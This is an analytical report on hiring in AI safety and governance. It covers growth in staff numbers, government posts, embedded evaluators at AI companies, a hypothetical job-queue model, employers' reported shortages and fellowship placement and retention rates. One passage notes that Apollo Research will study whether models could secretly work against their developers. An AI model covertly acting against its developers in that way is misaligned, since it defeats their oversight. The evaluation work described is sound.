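Changes in staff numbers give another rough estimate of openings. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), non-technical AI safety work, including governance and advocacy, grew from 100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 to about 500 in 2025. Technical staff doubled over the same period, from 300 to 600.

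Employers therefore added an average of about 133 non-technical posts a year. If growth was steady at about 71% a year, they added around 200 in the last of the three years. Both figures cover posts at every level. Replacing people who left would have created some further openings, which a count of total staff doesn't show.

Both totals come from a list of organisations the analyst could find. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the result was probably much too low because the list left out dozens of organisations that do some AI safety work. The organisers of the residency for generalists put the number of researchers at a few thousand, several times the analyst's figure. If the 2025 search was more thorough than the 2022 one, some of the fivefold growth comes from better counting. Even so, non-technical jobs have clearly grown fast since 2022.

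### Government jobs in 2025 and 2026

US federal cuts may have reduced junior openings, but there is little published evidence of this. In February 2025, as the Trump administration began to look for posts to cut, 80,000 Hours noticed more people searching its job board for work in Washington, but that doesn't show how many AI posts disappeared. The same year, IAPS researchers mapped gaps in AI security staff and obstacles to hiring across the federal government, and proposed a way to bring in extra people during a crisis. The government may have been short of AI security specialists while it was cutting other staff.

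Federal cuts can also add experienced people to the queue for jobs. The IAPS senior fellows for 2026 include a former career diplomat who led digital strategy at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and someone with more than 20 years in national security and foreign policy, including work for USAID and the defence department. Their biographies don't give reasons for any move. Officials like these would mostly compete for senior posts at think tanks, but an employer that can hire a former diplomat may decide not to create a junior post, especially if nobody has time to supervise a junior employee.

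The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accounted for 215 of the 386 public-sector listings in the three years of data, so a hiring freeze there would remove more than half of the government openings on the board. Of its listings, 84 asked for policy skills. The three-year total doesn't show whether AISI hired more people in 2026 than in 2024. In 2026 it was still advertising some early-career posts, including the six-month research assistant job.

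The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the largest AI models under the EU's AI Act, hardly appears in the data. Only a few public-sector listings came from the EU or its member states. This probably reflects the 80,000 Hours job board's stronger coverage of nonprofits more than actual hiring in Brussels. The office's own list of vacancies, with the grade of each, would be a better source.

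Public-sector jobs in different countries are not interchangeable either. Zurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that EU policy work usually means living in Brussels, US policy work means spending a lot of time in Washington, and some government posts require a security clearance or a particular degree. More openings in Britain would do little to help an American graduate who can't work in London.

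### New laws and embedded evaluators

Laws that require AI companies to manage risks should create work for regulators, auditors and the companies' own staff. GovAI planned research for 2026 on how companies can meet new requirements in California, New York and the EU, and on how to audit the developers of the most advanced models. At least one government job seems to follow directly from a law. In spring 2026 New York's Department of Financial Services advertised for a deputy director of "Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education", which matches the name of the state's new AI safety law. The listing asked for at least 10 years of experience, but a deputy director will probably need staff, some of whom could be juniors. A recent fellow would have a better chance of getting the one-year placement in California's Department of Technology.

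More recently, AI companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can examine training runs and speak to staff as well as test the finished model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in a September 2026 essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. At the end of that month, the leading American companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that included independent checks.

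Few people are involved so far. Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

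The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements date from 16 November 2026 and that Apollo's team is six people for four months. The post also argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's six and METR's six at Anthropic total 12 people, and the other groups will add some more at OpenAI.

These are assignments for existing organisations, so they don't show that anyone has hired a junior. Employers whose staff spend four months inside OpenAI may recruit to cover their other work. In spring 2026, METR advertised for a research engineer or scientist with five to nine years' experience. This is a single advert from before the promises, but that level of experience suits the work, since an evaluator has to question a company's researchers about their own training data.

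Money may also limit hiring. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. A nonprofit that pays its own staff to evaluate a company has little left for trainees.

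Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it has named as an embedded evaluator and will pay directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put $1 billion or more into AI safety within five years. If evaluation does produce many junior posts, they seem more likely to be at a large consultancy than at METR, because a consultancy has more money and more managers. The posts might go to people with auditing or software experience, and might never appear on an AI safety job board. By November 2026 there was evidence of contracts and a few small teams, but it was too early to expect adverts for beginners.

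### A queue with invented numbers

Competition can become heavy even if the numbers of graduates and jobs stay the same each year. Suppose every year 400 people finish governance fellowships and employers have 150 jobs open to them. Half of those who don't get a job give up before the next year, and the rest keep looking.

In the first year, 400 people compete for 150 jobs and 250 miss out. Half of those leave, so 125 are still looking when the next 400 arrive, making 525 competitors in the second year. Of the 375 who miss out that year, about 188 stay, which brings the third year's total to 588. The number keeps rising by smaller amounts until it settles at 650. At that point, 150 people get jobs each year, 250 leave, and 250 join the next 400 graduates.

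More generally, let G be the number of graduates a year, J the number of jobs, and s the share of unsuccessful people who keep looking. If W is the number waiting at the start of a year, then s(W + G − J) are waiting at the end of it. The queue stops growing when the two are equal, which gives:

W = s(G − J) / (1 − s)

When s is one half, the waiting group equals the yearly gap between graduates and jobs, which is 250 here. Once the group has settled at that size, the number of people looking for work would stay the same from year to year, even though 250 trained people were giving up annually. Someone who looked only at that number might conclude that nothing was wrong. Each job would have 4.3 candidates, of whom only 2.7 would be new graduates.

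The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Case | New job-seekers a year | Jobs a year | Share who give up | Waiting | Competing | Candidates per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 400 | 150 | Half | 250 | 650 | 4.3 |
| Fewer people give up | 400 | 150 | A quarter | 750 | 1,150 | 7.7 |
| Outsiders take 50 of the jobs | 400 | 100 | Half | 300 | 700 | 7.0 |
| Half of the graduates aren't looking | 200 | 150 | Half | 50 | 250 | 1.7 |

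If the field encouraged unsuccessful graduates to keep trying, there would be more candidates for every job, but the number hired each year would still be 150.

All four cases are compatible with the published figures. Zurek's figure for graduates, in the mid-hundreds, is close to 400, but the IAPS cohort shows that many graduates may be students or already have jobs, as in the last row. The 150 jobs are plausible, given about 300 policy listings and 130 to 200 extra non-technical staff a year, both at mixed levels. Former officials and others who never did a fellowship take some of those jobs, though nobody knows how many. The share who give up is the least certain number, and the size of the waiting group depends heavily on it. There are also several queues, since graduates in Brussels and Washington rarely compete for the same jobs.

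The comparison of growth rates is somewhat more reliable than any estimate of the queue, because a job board that misses half of all jobs every year still gives the right growth rate. Places at GovAI and Pivotal grew by 133% in 2025 while listings grew by about 19%, and it would take a large change in how the board worked to close that gap. However, two programmes are a small sample, and neither trains only people who want junior governance jobs. Non-technical jobs had also grown about fivefold since 2022, so some of the new places in 2025 may have been for existing jobs with too few trained candidates.

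## Why do employers report shortages while candidates queue?

Employers who report a shortage mostly want people who can work with little supervision and who already understand AI risk. Few people fit that description after a three-month fellowship, so juniors can queue for jobs while other posts stay open for months. This explains much of the disagreement between employers and candidates, but some people in the queue have decades of experience in other fields, and some posts probably stay open because employers are very cautious.

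### The dispute over "talent constraint"

Much of the AI safety field grew out of effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible. People in the movement have often called it "talent-constrained", meaning short of people rather than money. The job-seeker Siobhan Ball disputed this in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025). She had applied for about 25 jobs since January. Most drew 300 to 400 applicants, and one drew more than 1,200. She argued that the supply of candidates far exceeded demand, and that repeatedly urging people to consider a career in the movement could start to look like a pyramid scheme. Another applicant, who has three doctorates, reported almost 50 unsuccessful applications in two years. The jobs Ball applied for were spread across several causes, so they are only indirect evidence about AI governance.

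Some readers thought these numbers exaggerated the competition. One was sure that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications were automated or hopeless, but gave no data. An 80,000 Hours employee said that five hiring rounds she ran there drew between 91 and 137 applicants each. She suspected that many of the 715 jobs then on the 80,000 Hours board got few or no applications from within the movement, though only the employers have those figures.

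The optimists can point to real vacancies. Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, from July 2025, listed jobs and fellowships at 12 organisations, two of which had already stopped taking applications. He was then recruiting for IAPS, which he co-founded, and now leads policy work at the AI Policy Network, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*.

Many of the posts would not have suited a new graduate. IAPS asked for at least one year of relevant experience for its researchers, five years for senior researchers and six for research managers. A Princeton programme that places fellows in government agencies asked for seven years and an advanced degree. The clearest openings for beginners were research assistant posts at CNAS, junior fellowships at the Horizon programme in Washington and perhaps an analyst post at Encode, an advocacy group.

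*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. Barnes concluded that one to three years of policy experience is plenty for a newcomer to AI policy. Several respondents thought that someone with that much relevant experience could learn enough about AI safety from a BlueDot course or a fellowship, except for technical research jobs. This should reassure someone who has spent two years in a ministry, but a student with a fellowship and no policy job still lacks the experience. Barnes doesn't report how many respondents gave each answer or how many posts they had failed to fill.

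The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board has told candidates that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the background knowledge and skills a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff, even when the problem they work on needs more people. A critic replied that any employer with 300 good applicants will pick whoever needs the least supervision, which is how employers behave when candidates are plentiful. The critic added that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic hired people who didn't quite fit and trained them. If organisations lack managers, funders could pay for more middle managers and training. Another critic compared the recruiters to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers.

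The two sides partly mean different things by "need". One 80,000 Hours employee argued under Ball's post that the problems need more people whether or not the movement's organisations do. That can be true even if a newcomer has little chance of getting a paid job. But someone choosing a career will reasonably take "we need more people" as a claim about jobs.

Employers also defend long searches by arguing that the best candidate is much better than the next. A commenter on Ball's post cited a 2024 survey in which the movement's leaders valued their first choice above their second by a median of $50,000 for a junior role and $225,000 for a senior one. Ball said seven people responded to the survey.

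Another commenter pointed out that the figures imply a gap between the first and second choice of about a third of the post's total value. An employer should then be equally happy with the first choice working about two-thirds of full time or the second choice working full time, which the commenter doubted for most jobs. Employers may also overrate their ability to rank people. If they ran the same selection five times with different tasks and got three or four different winners, the top candidate in any one round would probably not be far ahead of the second. The survey suggests that a long search is worth much less for a junior post than for a senior one.

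### What 23 hiring interviews found

MATS has published the fullest account of the employers' side. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, and summarised his impressions rather than counting answers. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, and MATS cautions that its conclusions about governance rest on a smaller number, which it doesn't give. MATS trains people for these employers, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter. It didn't interview candidates.

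The main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Even an organisation with money to hire can give each senior researcher only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring falls. Employers therefore looked for experienced researchers who could set their own direction and contribute at once. Internal limits on staff numbers also prevented some larger organisations from growing, even though they had the capacity.

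MATS sorts people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an established line of research, Connectors start new ones, and Amplifiers manage people and projects or turn technical work into action. Technical employers mostly wanted Iterators in 2025, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI does more of the routine work. Demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance and policy.

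When a reader asked how well the 2024 version of the study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but thought the types were still sound and the emphasis was shifting. The study's forecasts therefore deserve limited weight in planning several years of training.

Employers made six suggestions for training programmes, two of which conflict. Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would yield less research but let them assess four to five times as many people.

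Employers also wanted each mentor to complete a standard evaluation of a fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence, because ordinary academic references praise everyone. They suggested that technical fellows practise on large shared codebases, and that governance fellows work inside real policy processes, such as those of a congressional office or an agency. MATS considers this experience far more valuable than an isolated policy project. Employers also suggested teaching researchers more about strategy, including forecasting and which threat models (accounts of how AI could cause severe harm) are plausible.

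Most of these suggestions would improve the graduates or the information about them without adding supervisors. A standard evaluation might fill posts that employers leave open because they can't tell who is good. But if employers are short of supervisors' time, it would mostly change which graduate gets the job. Work in a congressional office is more promising, because the office's own staff do the supervising.

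### From few supervisors to few first jobs

Supervision limits how many juniors an employer can hire. Suppose a think tank has four senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors, and juniors stay for two years. It can employ eight juniors, so it has four junior openings a year. More applicants would not change that, and more money would do so only if the think tank used it to recruit another supervisor, which would add one opening a year. In general, S supervisors with k juniors each provide Sk/t openings a year if juniors stay t years on average.

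Fellowships can use up the same supervision time. If each of the four senior researchers always mentors one fellow, and a fellow needs as much attention as an employee, the think tank can supervise only four junior employees and has two openings a year. With four three-month rounds, it would also train 16 fellows a year, most of whom would have to look for work elsewhere. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because fellowships also use outside mentors, some of whom would not otherwise manage anybody. Still, an organisation that trains more fellows can end up hiring fewer junior employees as a result.

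Scarce supervision also makes a bad hire more expensive, since a struggling employee takes time from everyone else. In the debate under Ball's post, someone from a careers organisation for animal advocacy estimated that a bad hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round. By that estimate, hiring a known person without an open round saves money unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by more than 20 to 33 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the value of finding someone better in an open round, which was one of the main arguments for holding one.

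Employers therefore rely heavily on people they trust. In the MATS interviews, employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, than to credentials, interviews or publications. Organisations across AI governance ask GovAI to recommend candidates, according to its 2026 job advert *Talent Program Manager*. Employers also refer candidates they have rejected to other organisations. 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently* recounts its writer's rejection in 2018 by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which then referred him to the organisation that hired him. He also admits rejecting several qualified candidates for every person he hired.

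Headhunters handle some of the searches that job boards miss. De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the group's headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. The service had helped place just over 40 people since 2025. Some searches were probably still open, and others may have ended with a hire from elsewhere, but the figures show many employers searching and few matches. According to a guess in one guide for newcomers, 30% to 50% of paid jobs in the movement are filled without a traditional open round.

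Newcomers without a fellowship have few ways to get a trusted reference, and without a reference they have little chance of getting a job that would provide one. Fellowships help, but only the few people they admit. If most employers hire only people who need no training, the field produces few new supervisors and the shortage continues.

Employers' caution adds to the problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who averaged 15 years of experience, and with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed ready for the next stage. Yet interviewees described posts that stayed open for months, and some employers explicitly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire. One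 applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

Most of the career-changers came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so frustrated people may be overrepresented. Employers also have some reason to be careful. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background excelled.

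A shortage of recruiters can also limit hiring. In *Recruiting Associate / Specialist*, 80,000 Hours reports that its teams could use many more people than it has the capacity to hire, so an applicant it turned away might well have been useful to it.

### What governance employers want

Employers told MATS that the main gap among candidates for governance jobs was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials actually make policy. Much of this knowledge, such as when to raise an issue or how to get a proposal through a bureaucracy, comes only from doing the work. Successful candidates could also build relationships with people who disagreed with them and accept partial wins, which other, equally analytical candidates often could not do.

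BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes much the same person, though as a lead rather than an assistant. Its composite "policy lead" has worked directly with government, knows the right people and can turn technical research into clear memos. The employers wanted a strong record outside AI safety and serious engagement with the risks, but did not insist on years in the field. BlueDot presents its own free course as the way to gain that background, so it benefits from the claim that background is the main barrier.

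In its 2026 advert, GovAI also gives experience as the main need. Its fellowship page lists managers, communicators and policy specialists as sought-after, and the advert adds research supervisors. According to the advert, such people often lack knowledge of AI governance and a clear way into the field. GovAI now trains 60 to 70 fellows in each of two rounds a year, so one organisation can see a shortage of experienced people and still reject nearly all its fellowship applicants.

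Some employers want people with both technical and policy skills, such as someone who can apply knowledge of information security or model testing to a draft law. In 2023 Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* reported a particular shortage of technical researchers who could work on questions that were not yet precisely defined. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites newer, unpublished data that suggest a strong need for people with both skills and for experienced political operators. The need seems to have lasted, although Clarke spoke to a small number of employers and outsiders can't check the newer data.

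Most government jobs probably don't require this combination. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, many government and national security roles need less technical skill than people expect, and clear writing and the ability to brief busy officials often matter more. 80,000 Hours also points out that many US policy roles are partisan, so a candidate's options depend on which party is in power as well as on the citizenship and clearance rules.

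Nationality rules divide the market further. Wildeford's 2025 list includes an analyst post at AISI that was open only to UK nationals and jobs at the European Commission's AI Office that were open only to EU citizens. Horizon's fellows did not need US citizenship, but they did need the right to work in the United States. An employer in Brussels can therefore be short of EU citizens who understand AI while graduates from other countries queue in London and Washington.

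Several modest requirements can together rule out nearly every candidate. In a hypothetical group of 100 fellowship graduates, 40 are EU citizens, 25 have worked in policy and 33 have technical training. If these traits are unrelated, only about three graduates have all of them (100 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.33), and some of those may not want to live in Brussels.

Employers may also turn away people with the experience they say they need. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. Those conversations were general and didn't concern particular jobs, but five of the interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that rewarded familiarity with the AI safety community, such as attending its events or knowing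 its vocabulary. An official with 15 years in a ministry could easily fail such questions, and the employer might then count the search as evidence of a shortage.

### Do research fellowships train the wrong people?

The shortage seems worse outside research. The organisers of the new residency for generalists report that research postings often draw dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research postings often draw hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The organisers based this on their own experience and anecdotes from other organisations, and published it to recruit for a programme meant to solve the problem. Zurek heard similar anecdotes.

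The hiring manager who found at least 20 promising people in a round gives a different impression, but was counting those ready for the next stage and probably did not require all three qualities at that point. The number of "qualified" applicants depends heavily on whether an employer expects them to know the field already or is willing to teach them.

Other evidence from employers suggests that researchers are easier to find. In the 2024 survey of the movement's leaders, the most sought-after skills included strategy, people management and experience of government and the media, while general research and forecasting ranked among the least valued. A hiring manager who discussed the survey under Ball's post could think of tens or hundreds of people worth hiring as researchers, but had much more trouble finding anyone who could develop and carry out a research strategy independently.

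A graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who have not yet started university, argued in 2025 that training programmes cause the imbalance. The graduate counted over 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, of which only three were for non-researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Fellowships select for research skill, and those who get in are more likely to stay in the field, so many of the people who later run organisations or do advocacy were chosen for their research skill. The graduate gave the example of someone at the 94th percentile in research, too low for a fellowship, who might be at the 99th percentile in advocacy.

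The author also illustrated a hiring bias with two invented candidates for a senior management job. Applicant A did MATS, became a researcher and rose to research manager. Applicant B has an MBA and years of experience managing people at a technology company, and has put a lot of unpaid effort into AI safety. The author claimed that many employers would consider A more committed, because a research fellowship is a recognisable sign of commitment and B's path has no equivalent.

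An experienced hiring manager preferred A on that information, having trained technical people to manage adequately but being unable to give B enough technical understanding to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching maths to non-technical staff at one organisation, all of whom dropped out. The author conceded the point. But the hiring manager also partly supported the original argument. The manager had made four good hires with less conventional backgrounds, and thought two or three of them might have been rejected if the person reading their CVs had not happened to recognise what made them stand out.

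The objection is strongest for managers of technical teams and much weaker for people who lobby legislators or run coalitions, because the skills that governance employers told MATS they lacked are mostly political and social. A policy research fellowship teaches some of the necessary writing skills but does little to show whether a person can win over a hostile committee aide.

Another commenter suggested that few programmes place juniors in operations work because doing it badly can damage the whole organisation, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Advocacy probably carries a similar risk, since a clumsy meeting can end an organisation's relationship with a legislator's office. Employers therefore have a reason to prefer trainees who write papers, even if they most need people for other work.

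### Are AI tools raising the bar for junior analysts?

AI tools seem to be raising hiring standards in software. Employers told MATS that senior engineers use coding agents far more effectively than juniors. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement who can direct AI systems.

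The case that AI favors experienced policy analysts over juniors is mostly an inference from software. AI models can now help with the research part of an assistant's job at a think tank such as CNAS. A model's draft may still misdescribe which agency has authority over something, and a junior who has never worked in government is less likely to notice. If so, experienced staff would have the same advantage in think tanks as in software. But a junior could also use AI tools to learn how an agency works and need less of a supervisor's time, which would ease the supervision bottleneck. Neither Barnes nor BlueDot reports that employers had cut junior policy jobs because of AI, although neither set out to ask about it. Yearly counts of research assistants at the same think tanks would be better evidence than employers' expectations.

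There is more direct evidence that AI has changed how employers select people for written work. The 80,000 Hours writer has seen candidates submit barely edited AI answers to work tests, but advises against this because employers can use the same tools and want to know what the candidate would add. A junior analyst therefore has to improve on a model's first draft, which is harder than writing a competent memo was a few years ago.

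AI also makes written applications less informative. Recruiters interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described CVs that matched the job advert too closely to be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss their listed experience on a call. When employers can't trust written applications, they have more reason to hire someone a colleague has worked with. That hurts juniors who have no such connection, whether or not AI can do the job they applied for.

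## What happened to graduates who did not find a role?

Fellowships often report how many of their graduates succeeded, but rarely how many looked for a job in the field and failed to get one. Published success rates range from about 60% to over 90%, and each programme defines success differently. The clearest count of unemployed graduates comes from MATS, where 3 of 18 survey respondents had no paid work five months after finishing. Most of the 18 were technical researchers, and there seems to be no comparable public count for governance graduates.

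### What the programmes report

GovAI uses the narrowest definition, counting only longer-term roles in AI governance. According to its annual report, about 60% of alumni have one a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary jobs or other fields, and GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance, such as technical research, as another field. At a 60% rate, about 32 of the 81 fellows from 2025 would not have a longer-term governance role a year later, though some of them would have chosen a doctorate or gone back to a job they already had. GovAI now has a database of its alumni's careers, which might distinguish these people from alumni who looked for a governance role and didn't find one, but the annual report gives only the overall rate.

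Talos trains people for European AI policy through an online reading group, a summit in Brussels and a placement. In a fundraising post, Talos reported that 58 of its 83 alumni since 2022 (70%) had moved into roles "directly contributing to AI safety", which means 25 had not. Talos calls its success "independently validated" by a 2025 survey in which AI safety organisations ranked it second in the world as a source of policy talent. That survey measures Talos's reputation among employers, so it can't confirm the 70%.

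The placements make Talos's 70% figure harder to interpret. They last four to six months and Talos pays for them, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, a notice from the Centre for Future Generations, one of the host organisations. A fellow on placement can look like a think tank employee. If Talos counted any current placements as roles, the 70% would include jobs that Talos was funding.

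Horizon, the Washington programme that places fellows in government offices and think tanks, reports the highest rate. Over 90% of its alumni moved to full-time roles in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon covers emerging technology in general, so some of these jobs may have little to do with AI. An older assessment, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gives a 100% placement rate, but this means only that Horizon found every fellow a host office. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, thought it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers.

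| Programme | Reported share | Who is in the count | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 60% | Alumni one year on | Longer-term role in AI governance |
| Talos | 70% | All 83 alumni since 2022 | Role contributing directly to AI safety |
| MATS | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Work on AI safety or security |
| Horizon | Over 90% | Alumni | Full-time role in policy or government |

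Programmes define success differently, so someone who leaves a fellowship for a trade policy job at the US Department of Commerce would raise Horizon's success rate and lower GovAI's.

Other programmes publish names instead of rates. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows and lists 27 who work on risks from advanced AI. ERA chose the 27 because they do this work, so the list does not show what happened to the other 170 or more. Some of them probably never meant to work on AI, since ERA used to recruit junior researchers interested in any existential risk. ERA warned that an earlier account of its alumni's careers, published in 2023, was not proof of impact, and mentioned an internal evaluation that it might publish later.

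Such lists also go out of date. ERA lists one 2023 fellow as being at GovAI, but according to her longer profile on the same page, she left a one-year post there for a governance job at Microsoft. Pivotal has 129 alumni and names nine places they have gone on to, one of which is Anthropic's fellowship, another training post. These lists and the one IAPS publishes leave out people who went back to their old profession or are still looking for a role.

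### Do 80% really stay in the field?

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles that listed at least one of nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, IAPS, Apart, PIBBS (for researchers who have or are working on doctorates) and Tarbell (which trains journalists). He went through the profiles by hand and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

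Clay presented the 80% as a rough indication. He had produced it quickly during a summer research project, using AI tools to extract the data. He decided himself who worked in AI safety, and when a reader surprised by the figure asked for his definition, he replied that he had no formal one and had been judging by eye. The lack of a definition matters most for governance graduates, because an official who spends one day a week on AI regulation could go in either group, whereas a researcher at a safety nonprofit clearly works in AI safety.

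The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship when Clay collected the profiles. If he counted them as working in AI safety, they raised the rate. Suppose 100 of the 647 were current fellows. Then 80% of the whole sample is about 518 people, of whom 418 had finished their fellowship, so the rate among the 547 graduates would be 76%.

Missing alumni are a bigger problem. Clay estimated that his profiles covered between a third and a half of everyone who had done these fellowships. One reader pointed out that MATS reported 446 alumni, while Clay had found 218. The reader suggested that some of the missing people had left the field and no longer listed MATS, and that others were senior enough to have removed it to avoid messages from strangers. The reader thought the first explanation was more likely, and it probably is, since people who leave the field have little reason to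 list an AI safety fellowship.

The effect on the overall rate is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of alumni in the sample, p the share of those who stayed in the field, and q the share who stayed among everyone else. The overall retention rate is then:

R = cp + (1 − c)q

If the sample covers half of all alumni and only 50% of the others stayed, the overall rate is 65% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%). If the sample covers a third, the overall rate is 60%.

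| Share of missing alumni who stayed | Overall rate if the sample covers half | Overall rate if it covers a third |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 30% | 55% | 47% |
| 0% | 40% | 27% |

The bottom row is very unlikely, because some people don't use LinkedIn much. But the 80% figure is accurate only if the missing alumni stayed at the same rate as the ones Clay found, and there are good reasons to expect a lower rate.

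The main evidence that the missing alumni did well is MATS's report, made while recruiting for its ninth round, that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. If MATS traced nearly all of those alumni, then the ones missing from LinkedIn stayed in the field at about the same rate as the rest, at least at MATS. But MATS hasn't explained how it got the figure. In 2024, its survey was incomplete, so staff were looking up where each former participant worked, which they thought was usually public. A search of public profiles would miss many of the same people Clay missed. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS gave the figure as "about 80% of alumni", without the cut-off date. Clay found the agreement with MATS reassuring, but about a third of his profiles were MATS alumni, so some agreement was to be expected.

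Surveys also miss some graduates. In a 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems act as people intend. Only 72 people replied, 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes. If half of the non-respondents were also doing alignment research, the overall rate would be about 63%.

MATS's next alumni survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. In its internal analysis, MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound. The results may be unreliable even as an upper bound. Of the 106 respondents in the analysis, 33 belonged to the summer 2025 round or its extension, so many had only just finished or were still in the programme. The analysis puts 94% of one group of 18 at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which makes sense only if most of them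 were counted in both categories.

A rate of about 60% to 70% seems a better guess than 80% for all nine programmes together. Talos's figure is in that range, and GovAI's 60% would probably be higher if it included safety work outside governance. The guess depends heavily on the assumed 50% rate for the missing alumni.

Even an accurate retention rate would not show what the fellowship contributed, because programmes select people who already want to work in the field. *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), a study by Harvard's People Lab of a fellowship programme outside AI, compared fellows with finalists who did not become fellows. Fellows were more likely to work in government, a gap that narrowed over time but lasted at least eight years. The study found no evidence that fellows were more likely to be employed at all. MATS could make a similar comparison between the people it admitted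 in summer 2026 and the 63 it put on its waiting list. If, say, 80% of the fellows and 70% of the waiting list were working in AI safety three years later, the programme would have made a difference for about one fellow in ten.

### Taking a second fellowship

Clay found that 72 of the 647 people (11.1%) did another fellowship after the one he was tracking. This finding is firmer because it took less judgement than deciding who works in AI safety, although he also found that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes.

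| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

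The share who go on to another fellowship is probably higher than 11.1%, because people still in their first one have not had time to start a second. With 100 current fellows in the sample, the rate among graduates would be about 13%. The IAPS row is also unreliable. Only four of its 12 people had done another fellowship, but Clay counted nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, so the row must be missing at least five people who did both.

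A graduate might take a second fellowship because no job has come up. The fellowship pays a stipend, keeps the person in contact with employers, and looks better on a CV than a gap. When MATS surveyed 16 people at the end of its 2024 extension, a few were wondering whether to join MATS again as their "best, realistic option". Several others worried about how few safety jobs there were. One reader of Clay's analysis noted that some fellows go on to a second programme, and asked how many did it mainly for the money and would have preferred a grant.

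A second fellowship can also be useful training. Someone who has finished ERA may need a GovAI fellowship to get a research post, much as students often do several internships before they graduate. One commenter made that comparison after finding that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and wasn't worried by the repeat participation. Another thought it natural that some people need three months to change careers and others need six.

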